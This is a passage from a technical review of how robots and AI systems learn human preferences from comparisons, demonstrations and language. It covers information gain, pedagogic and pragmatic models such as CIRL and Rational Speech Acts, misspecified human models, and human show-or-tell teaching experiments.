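The number of bits that speech or a demonstration carries depends on what else the person could have said or done and on how the robot thinks they chose. Speech has one advantage, because it usually offers more alternatives. Somebody carrying a mug across this room can choose between only two routes, but can choose among eight lists of things to tell the robot to avoid.

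The choice between speaking and acting may also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct the path of a robot heading for lava or switch the robot off. When every available correction led through the lava, the person switched the robot off. A robot that took into account that the person could have corrected its path became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. When the person corrected the path instead of switching the robot off, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered. The method backfired if the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, because the robot still treated that choice as evidence of what the person valued.

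### The one-bit ceiling

A comparison between two options carries at most one bit. This is true, but only on average. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, write the expected gain from a question as

I = H(answer) − H(answer | w)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the robot. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the owner's weights, which measures how much the owner answers at random. An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and the second term is never negative, so the answer can give the robot at most 1 bit of information about the weights.

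For the two routes, the robot assigns the table route a probability of 5½/8 = 11/16, so the first term is 0.90 bits. Three of the eight owners would choose either route with equal probability, so the second term is 3/8, or 0.375 bits. The question therefore gains 0.52 bits on average. The likelier answer gains only 0.27 bits, as already calculated. The less likely answer, the route past the laptop and the person, leaves four owners with probabilities of 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 and gains 1.08 bits. The ceiling applies to the average gain across answers, so a single answer can exceed it if it is surprising enough.

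A better question would yield the full bit. Suppose the robot offers one path that passes only the laptop and a slightly longer one that passes none of the objects, and it knows that the owner slightly dislikes delay. Owners who mind about the laptop choose the longer path and the rest choose the shorter one, so the answer splits the eight owners evenly and no owner chooses at random. Two more questions of the same kind, about the person and the table, would bring the total to 3 bits. The robot got as much from treating one sentence as a complete list, but that required an assumption about what the owner left out. With the questions, the robot instead needs to know which three objects to ask about.

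Choosing questions this way is called active learning. The second term keeps the robot from asking about two identical paths, which it might otherwise do because nobody can predict the reply. Nadagouda and colleagues add that people also answer unreliably when two options have too little in common, so their method looks for pairs that are neither too similar nor too different. In their simulations, the method estimated preferences more accurately than asking randomly generated questions did.

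The approach also works with people. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), the researchers first asked participants to rank the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Each participant then answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by an older rule called volume removal, which picks questions to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible. Participants saw the behaviour that resulted from each set of answers, and significantly preferred the one based on information gain in both tasks. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) adopts the same measure because earlier work had found it consistently gave better results, but notes the practical drawback that questions have to come one at a time, because each depends on all the previous answers.

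An answer can carry at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a question with four equally likely answers could yield 2 bits. People may not be able to use the extra capacity, however. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared a slider with a choice that included an "About Equal" button. The slider allows much finer answers, but the learned rewards did not differ significantly, and participants found the buttons slightly easier. The choice of question seemed to matter more. Behaviour learned from questions chosen by information gain was 1.95 times as likely to get the better rating as behaviour learned from random questions, though this result was borderline significant.

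### A few messages or a great many

In the room with two routes, a demonstration gave no more information than a comparison, but real rooms have far more than two routes. An owner who never makes mistakes and demonstrates one path out of a thousand has shown that it is at least as good as each of the other 999. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured this advantage in a small simulated world. They gave the learner five messages of a single kind and checked how many sets of weights were still possible. Demonstrations left the fewest and emergency stops the most, with comparisons and corrections in between.

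With unlimited messages, the order changed, and comparisons left the fewest possibilities, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank a bad path against a worse one, whereas a demonstration shows only what the owner thinks is best.

Jeon and colleagues had found much the same when they let a learner choose which kind of message to request. In their grid worlds, with three unknown weights and ten requests, demonstrations were best at the start, when the learner had almost no information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave most of the speed of demonstrations and the precision of comparisons. Neither experiment included sentences. A description such as "Keep away from the laptop" would presumably be most useful early on, because it identifies which features matter but not their exact weights.

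### When the person doesn't notice

These figures all assume that the person notices what is at stake. Suppose one of two videos shows the mug passing over a power socket behind the laptop. Most viewers overlook the socket, though they would care a great deal if they noticed it. Their answers split about evenly, so a robot using the noisy-choice formula concludes that they don't care.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts this into the formula by letting β vary from question to question as a measure of attention. The log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other) are

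η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see on full reflection and η is a habit, such as favouring whichever option comes first. An even split may mean that Δ is small, so the options really are close, or that β is small, so the difference is hidden. The answers alone can't distinguish these. When attention is low, the information in each answer falls with the square of β, so half the attention leaves a quarter of the information.

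The closer people's choices are to chance, the more answers the robot needs. Suppose it wants to know which of two paths is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. If people pay enough attention to pick the better path 55% of the time, Xing's lower limit is just over 80 answers. If they pick it 52.5% of the time, the limit is more than 320. Choosing cleverer questions reduces the number needed only if those questions make the difference between the paths easier to see.

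Uneven attention causes a worse problem. If β is the same for every question, the robot may get the overall scale of the rewards wrong but still rank the options correctly, whereas a β that varies can change the ranking. In Xing's example, three options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. The majority therefore chooses the better option in every pair. The learner then fits a single score to each option with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the standard name for the noisy-choice formula with two options.

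The log-odds of these answers are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. With C's score fixed at 0, matching them would require A to score 0.4, B to score 2, and A to be 0.4 above B, which is impossible. If each pair appears equally often, the best compromise roughly satisfies 2a − b = 0.8 and 2b − a = 1.6, so A scores about 1.07 and B about 1.33. The learner ranks B first, although A is the best option and most people said so. More answers of the same kind make it more confident in this ranking.

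The ranking reversal is possible, but it is much less clear how often it happens in practice. Xing looked for signs of it in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from different language models. Xing excluded ties and rarely compared pairs, leaving 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was variation that no set of single scores could produce, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would create on average. The excess is statistically significant, but using a single score per model lost only about 0.003 bits per vote. Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and questions could also have caused the excess, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result.

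Xing also measured how much information real answers carry, using an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, of which only 0.0001 bits concerned the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took longer over close calls. Some participants were six times as sensitive to the same difference as others. The task didn't involve preferences, so 0.33 bits is not an estimate for coffee robots, but it shows how far below the ceiling ordinary answers can fall even when people know exactly what to look for.

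A few words from the robot may help people notice features they have neglected. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first infers from the owner's demonstrations which features the owner attended to. It keeps what it learned about those, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant have weights near zero. Its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the information-gain rule picks questions about them. The robot also explains to the owner which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. In simulation, the corrected starting beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when there were few questions. In a study with people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better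 together.

### What a pile of comparisons recovers

A learner often has to use comparisons that somebody else chose and collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from such data without assuming that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The data determine only how often each option beats each other option. One score per option can reproduce these frequencies exactly if there is a positive function h such that, for every two options y and y′, the number of times y beats y′ divided by the number of times y′ beats y equals h(y)/h(y′). This holds, for example, when the winning and losing options in each pair come independently from two separate sources.

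If no such function exists, the learner converges on the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies, and pairs that appear more often count for more. The result therefore depends partly on which questions somebody happened to ask. One warning sign, according to Pukdee and colleagues, is data in which the better option is an edited version of the worse one. An owner who nudges the robot's path creates this kind of pair, so a robot should be cautious about combining corrections with ordinary comparisons.

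They also identify two things that determine how many comparisons a learner needs. The margin is how far apart the true scores are, and connectivity is how well the comparisons link the options that the learner will later have to rank. If the coffee robot has only compared laptop paths with other laptop paths and table paths with other table paths, it can rank the paths within each group but can't rank a laptop path against a table path.

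Pukdee and colleagues tested this on four existing collections of preference data. They trained a simple scoring model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on the test set of one of the collections, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. One trained on SHP, which had smaller margins but the best connectivity, managed 78%. The other two collections focus on safety and had larger margins than SHP but poor connectivity, and their models scored 74% and 75%. (A separate reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, so these percentages measure agreement with that model.)

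### Bits for effort

Even if a demonstration narrows the possibilities more than a comparison does, it may not be worth the effort for somebody who has to push a heavy robot arm around. Merker and colleagues consider comparisons less effort because the robot produces both paths and the person only has to pick one. They also argue that asking for another demonstration puts the work back on a person who has already struggled to show those features. Watching and comparing two paths still takes attention, however.

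Quick answers can take more effort in total. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as fast and easy to give, but a robot needs more of them because each contains so little information. It lists several ways to measure the burden, including the number of requests, the time each one takes and the mental load, and these can give different results.

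Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, calculated how to divide a fixed amount of effort between rating single items and comparing two. Their method treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality, much as Jeon and colleagues treat praise as a comparison with what the person expected. They assumed, rather than measured, that a comparison takes either three or eight times as much effort as a rating. In simulations with 100 items, where getting the best ones right mattered most, a mixture did better than either kind alone, because ratings picked out the promising items with little effort and comparisons then put those in order. With the most effort allowed in one simulation, the agreement between the learned and true scores rose from about 0.6 with a single kind to over 0.9 with both, where 1 is perfect agreement. The proportions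 made little difference as long as each kind received at least a tenth of the effort.

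## Mathematical models of a person who means to teach

A demonstration that the owner gives to teach the robot can help it learn even without words. If a robot learns better from people who talk to it, some of the improvement may come from their intent to teach rather than from language. Models of teaching without words help separate the two effects.

### Doing a task and showing it

Suppose you want to teach somebody what an even number is by giving three examples. Ho and colleagues compare 2, 2, 2 with 2, 18, 202. Drawing even numbers at random is equally likely to produce either set, but a pupil who saw the first might well conclude that "even" means "two". A good teacher picks examples that rule out the wrong ideas a pupil could form.

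Their model applies this to paths. It starts with somebody who is simply doing the task, and who follows the noisy-choice formula, P_doing(path | R). An observer who assumes this infers the reward function R by Bayes' rule, and a teacher then chooses a path for its effect on that observer:

P_observing(R | path) ∝ P_doing(path | R) P(R)

P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. At α = 0 the teacher chooses a path at random, and as α grows they become more likely to choose the one that conveys R best.

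Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people in each, excluding three for missing data. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Participants could reach one goal by going right and then up or up and then right, but going right first also looked like heading for a different goal in the lower right corner. Those showing a partner the goal chose the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

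The second experiment was closer to learning weights. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and participants either could step on a given colour safely or lost two points for doing so, which gives eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. Participants who only had to do the task took efficient routes. Those who knew somebody would watch them and then cross a different grid walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups won about the same number of points because the game didn't penalize extra steps, but an owner who has to push a heavy robot arm would need extra effort for every loop.

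Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. It recovered the true weights better from people who were showing than from people who were just doing the task. Showing helped because each extra pass over an orange tile is another choice that would be unlikely if orange were dangerous. So the intention to teach can improve learning without language, even when the algorithm does not account for that intention.

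### When the best performance is a poor lesson

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a two-player game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore gains by learning and the person gains by teaching, although the rules don't explicitly call for either. The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to make coffee for people who want it every morning, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

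Their main example shows why acting optimally can be a poor way to teach. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. The person's own turn is worth most if they make two staples, for a value of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour then concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items lose 0.02 in value, while the robot's gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the person should make one of each whenever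 θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid with several areas of high and low reward. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. In the researchers' illustration, a teaching path visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either three or ten features, the robot did significantly better after the teaching paths, even though it again used a standard algorithm that assumed the person was simply pursuing reward. The teaching paths worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy person. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so the person could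 not show the robot which one was right.

### A learner that expects a lesson

The robot can also take into account the person's intention to teach, as a pragmatic listener does with words. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) pairs such a robot with a noisily rational person who chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. In the paper's simulated kitchen, the person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and bread, and only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person waits. A literal robot misses the hint, but the pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it switches to soup.

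With four possible recipes and β = 5, the team cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected it, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed, and they could not simply name the meal they wanted. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the calculation exponentially smaller and solved larger games. The simulated person taught in these games too, and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

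Teaching by action has the problem that more than one convention can work, as Fisac and colleagues illustrate with two buttons. A person could press the blue button to ask for a blue object and the red one to ask for a red object, but the opposite arrangement would work equally well if both sides expected it. The mathematics does not favor either convention. With language, the speaker and the listener already share conventions, and the standard model of pragmatic listening starts from these.

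### Some of the cookies

The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, describes a listener who reasons about a speaker who reasons about a simpler listener. Let w be the fact that the speaker wants to convey and u an utterance. In the form that Sumers and colleagues give in *How to talk so AI will learn*, with the listener's prior written out, the three equations are:

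Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w) P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w)

The function 𝓛 represents the literal meaning of an utterance. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the utterance is true of w and 0 otherwise. U is the usefulness of the utterance, normally ln L₀(w | u), where L₀(w | u) is the probability that a literal listener would assign to the true w. With this choice, the speaker's equation becomes L₀(w | u)^β. This is Ho and colleagues' formula for showing, with a sentence in place of a path and β in place of α.

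Suppose there were three cookies on a plate and Alice says, "I ate some of the cookies." "Some" is true if she ate one, two or three, so a literal listener gives each number a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only if she ate three. If Alice did eat all three, a literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1 on hearing "all" but only 1/3 on hearing "some", so at β = 1 she would say "some" a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, "some" is the only true option, and she always says it. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the three possibilities weights of 1, 1 and 1/4, which makes the chance that she ate them all one in nine. At β = 3, the chance falls below 2%. The pragmatic listener now takes "some" to mean "some but not all", even though its literal meaning still allows all three.

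According to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), the framework has succeeded with this kind of inference, with how people pick out objects and with colour words, but mostly in controlled experiments. Its assumption that speakers cooperate and its dependence on the literal meanings of words are serious limitations. *(RSA)²* (2025) proves that the basic pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal listener has excluded. If an owner says their laptop cost "a million dollars", such a listener could not infer the real price.

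### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers and colleagues changed the speaker's goal. Their speaker chooses words that lead the listener to make good decisions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the same idea to describe what makes an explanation helpful.

The task is picking mushrooms, which come in nine kinds, one for each combination of colour (green, red or blue) and texture (spotted, solid or striped). Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid are neutral. A patch contains three different mushrooms, and the learner picks one. An instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom", names one of the nine kinds. A literal listener takes that mushroom if the patch contains it and otherwise picks at random. A description, such as "Spotted is +1", gives the value of one feature. The literal listener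 uses that value in every patch and treats the other features as neutral.

The speaker knows all the values and can see the learner's first patch, but not the later ones. If the horizon is H, the learner will pick from H patches in total, and the usefulness of an utterance is

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

where U_present is the reward the learner can expect in the visible patch and U_future is the average over all 84 possible patches. Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom worth +1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. With the noise that Sumers and colleagues assume in the listener's choices, three of the available utterances work out as follows.

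| Utterance | Present | Future | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch, but only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and nearly half of those also contain a better one. The remark about green is useless here because nothing in the patch is green, but it helps later because about three quarters of patches contain something green. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift from instructions to descriptions when they simulated all 84 starting patches. Instructions have a bigger initial advantage when patches contain more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to pick out the best one.

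A real learner may not know how far ahead the speaker is thinking. It can infer this together with the weights:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

Here s is the visible patch, and the sum is over the possible horizons. Speakers with short horizons tend to give instructions, so "Take the spotted red mushroom" suggests that the speaker is thinking only of this patch, and the listener generalises cautiously from it. "Spotted is +1" suggests a longer horizon and that the speaker is thinking of other patches too.

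To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each played a guide advising 28 tourists. Some tourists would visit only the visible patch, and others would go on to one or three more. Guides chose one utterance per tourist from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, giving 2,772 utterances in total. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more, as the model predicts.

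The researchers then gave the utterances to different simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn in a future patch. A listener picking at random would earn 0, and one with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. In a further test, the listeners could also learn from the mushrooms they picked. There the researchers measured regret, the total reward lost over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom.

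| Learner | Average future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it on the first measure, probably because people did not follow the model exactly even when the experiment fixed their horizon. Knowing the horizon worked better on regret. Taking the advice literally accounted for about 70% of the reduction in regret, and pragmatic reasoning accounted for the rest.

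The average also combines different results for the two kinds of utterance. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more future reward than the literal listener from instructions, but 0.07 less from descriptions. The literal listener learns nothing about colours or textures from an instruction, which in the regret test could keep it from choosing the best mushroom for a long time. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best of all nine kinds, and the literal listener kept taking it even after discovering better ones. Much of the pragmatic listener's advantage therefore comes from treating an instruction as evidence about rewards.

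The small loss on descriptions has a different cause. The model's speaker will exaggerate if that raises the expected reward. In the patch above, saying "Spotted is +2" would raise it from 0.77 to 0.99, because a noisy listener follows a stronger statement more reliably. The pragmatic listener therefore treats "Spotted is +1" as possibly meaning some other value. The participants nearly always told the truth, so the listener would have done better by believing them. Sumers and colleagues suggest combining their speaker's aim with the ordinary one of being truthful.

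The experiment made the listeners' task easier. People chose from fixed menus, the listeners were given the meaning of every word, and each tourist heard only one utterance. The guides could also look up the exact value of every feature, which few owners of a coffee robot could do for their own preferences.

### When nobody is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if a robot assumes a person is teaching when the person is only doing the task. In their example, a robot watches someone choose between a pavement and a lawn, and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who isn't teaching picks either route with equal probability, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both use the pavement.

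If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a literal robot that sees the person take the pavement concludes that there is a two in three chance that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot is certain that it is, because it assumes the person is teaching and would have crossed the grass if that were allowed. If the person was not teaching and the grass is fine, the pragmatic robot will be wrongly certain half the time. Failing to recognize a teacher is a milder mistake, since it only leaves the literal robot less sure than it could be.

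Milli and Dragan proved that this imbalance holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, which they write as U:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pragmatic)

The proof combines three inequalities. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as a literal robot does. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as somebody who isn't teaching. A literal robot is the best partner for somebody who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic robot does. Therefore, a robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is.

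Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot with a building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add another. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a 20% probability. If the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises this only to a third, because it assumes that half the people who want B would do the same. It then puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top, A is no longer possible. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it with a literal robot, however rational the robot believes them to be. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have removed all doubt by putting a block on top, so a block at the side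 must mean A.

The same game also shows that the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one when people don't teach. Suppose 20% of people want A. With people who teach, the pragmatic robot always builds the right shape. The literal robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time, whether people teach or not. With people who don't teach, the pragmatic robot builds A for everyone who wants A but also for half of those who want B, so it is right only 60% of the time. These figures follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the two robots do equally well if exactly half the people teach.

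Lazarski and Fernández Fisac would answer that the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which leaves them in greater control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This helps somebody who knows which signal to give more than somebody who gives it by accident. Their guarantee also requires the person to be perfectly rational and to have a separate signal for every goal that they can give without penalty. They tested it only in simulation.

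Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on human demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, using a model of teaching whose settings came from later work by Ho and others. As expected, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were showing it. But the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when both learned from people who were showing the task, although this difference was not significant.

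Part of the explanation seems to be that people told to teach don't always do so. The model of teaching fitted better than the model of doing for only 70% of the participants in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. A mixture of the two models predicted the demonstrations much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward.

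Milli and Dragan use a toy example of nine observations to show that predicting behaviour more accurately can make a robot worse at inferring people's goals. Three observations come from people with one goal and six from people with another. One person with the first goal and two with the second take the same ambiguous action. Suppose the robot assumes that the two goals are equally common. If its model matches the true frequency of the action for each goal, it gives the two goals equal probability when it sees the action. A less accurate model, which exaggerates how often people with the second goal take the action, gives that goal a probability of two thirds, which is right for these nine people. The less accurate model does better because its error happens to cancel the error in assuming that the goals are equally common. A robot's model of a person contains many assumptions, and correcting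 one of them may expose an error that it used to offset.

Sumers and colleagues respond to this criticism by arguing that a listener can infer how far ahead the speaker is thinking (the speaker's horizon) instead of assuming it. Their results partly support this. The listener that inferred the horizon did better than the two that assumed one, and those two did better than the literal listener. The listener that inferred the horizon also kept most of its advantage when the researchers changed how rational it believed speakers to be. But inferring the horizon protects a listener only from being wrong about the horizon. With descriptions, from which the literal listener can also draw lasting conclusions, a wrong assumption about exaggeration was enough to make the literal reading the better one, much as Milli and Dragan would predict.

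### How much a wrong model matters

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much the errors distort the reward function a robot infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the robot assumes and still lead it to a badly wrong reward function. Their construction is rather contrived, though, because the person's behavior has to differ from the model at precisely the actions the robot happened to record.

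With a further assumption about how behaviour depends on the weights, they proved a limit on the error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choices are from the probabilities the robot assigned to them, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the weights. The assumption rules out reversals, such as someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switching to vanilla when chocolate becomes even more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where the assumption fails.

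They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect piloting was wrong about where they wanted to land. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers moved the robot's model closer to the players' real behaviour. This result is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's toy example, but the two are compatible, because a better model lowers the upper bound on the error while the error itself can still rise within that bound.

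*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people were noisily rational did far more harm than their irrationality itself did when the robot knew about it. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. The robot assumed that they had considered both and concluded that the nearer one could not be much worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to work out exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. Other methods, described by Merker and colleagues, have the robot check how well any of its hypotheses explain the person's input and flag any input that none of them can explain.

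All of these results concern actions, and a wrong model of how people talk may do more or less harm. A teacher may also be wrong about what the robot already knows, for instance because somebody else in the household taught it something last week. Speech makes this easier to correct, because the robot can reply. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), the robot tells the teacher what it has understood, choosing the statement that will do most to correct the teacher's view of the robot's beliefs. The paper cites an earlier study in which people gave more informative lessons after hearing such statements, when the robot chose them with the teacher's likely biases in mind.

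## Experiments in which people teach people by showing or by telling

In the mushroom experiment, only the teachers were real people. In other experiments the learners are people too. They bring their own understanding of words and movements, so the researchers do not need to supply a speaker model. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of this kind. They paired strangers and gave every teacher the same thing to teach, but some teachers could only show it and others could only describe it.

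### Simple and complicated rules

The game had ten rounds. In each round, the learner saw 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. A hidden rule made each kind worth +1 or −1. The learner had 30 seconds to plan a route and eight seconds to collect objects. The teacher watched and could see the values. Afterwards the teacher either replayed the same round while the learner watched or typed messages that the learner could not reply to. In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished all ten rounds.

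The complexity of such a rule is the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it. "Blue objects are good" mentions one feature and has a complexity of 1. "Filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" has a complexity of 4. The hardest rules had a complexity of 6 and involved all three features. For example, filled shapes might be good unless they are pink triangles, and hollow shapes bad unless they are pink squares. A weighted sum of the three features can express only the simplest of these rules. In the rule with a complexity of 4, pink is good in a filled shape and bad in a hollow one, so no single weight for pink is correct for both. A robot would need "filled and pink" as a separate feature on its list.

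At the end, learners stated the value of each of the eight kinds. Those who had received messages got more of them right, and their lead grew with the complexity of the rule. The paper's regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations under the simplest rule, 2.3 times under the intermediate one and 3.6 times under the hardest. (These ratios come from a fitted line, which smooths over the differences between the three rules.)

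The amount of information each teaching method conveys helps explain the gap. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign two values to eight kinds of object, so a learner who considers them all equally likely needs 8 bits of information to identify the right one. The message about filled pink and hollow blue shapes supplies all 8. A demonstration that stays in one corner shows at most five of the eight kinds, so the learner has to guess the values of the others.

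Learners who watched demonstrations tended to guess a rule simpler than the true one. For example, someone who sees the teacher pick up mostly triangles may decide that triangles are good and everything else is bad. The difference between the two groups was only just significant. All the teachers struggled to convey the hardest rule, but demonstration learners also simplified the intermediate one. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that some teachers may have simplified on purpose, since a nearly correct rule can still earn a good score.

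Ten rounds of demonstrations should show the good kinds of object many times, so the learners' trouble probably came as much from memory and inference as from missing information. A robot with a perfect record of all ten rounds would not forget what it had seen, so the human results may overstate how much it would gain from being told.

### Teachers who cannot see what the learner sees

A message about filled pink shapes is useful because both people can see which shapes are filled and pink. In their second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' shape, colour and fill from some of the teachers, who could still see where every object was and what it was worth. The rules were of low or intermediate complexity.

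Teachers who wrote messages without seeing the features had to pick out individual objects, with phrases such as "top left the top 2 are negative". They wrote more than the teachers who could see the features, but under the intermediate rule their learners ended up knowing far less. Under the simple rule, their learners worked out the answer, but so slowly that they scored worse overall than learners who watched demonstrations. Hiding the features barely affected demonstrations. One teacher typed the value of every object in every round, so the task was possible but very laborious. A follow-up study that made the objects easier to refer to by rearranging them gave the same result.

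Under the intermediate rule, teachers who demonstrated rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard. When teachers wrote messages, both teachers and learners rated it easy if they shared the features and hard if they didn't. Demonstrating may therefore suit the owner of a capable robot, because it leaves the hard part to the learner.

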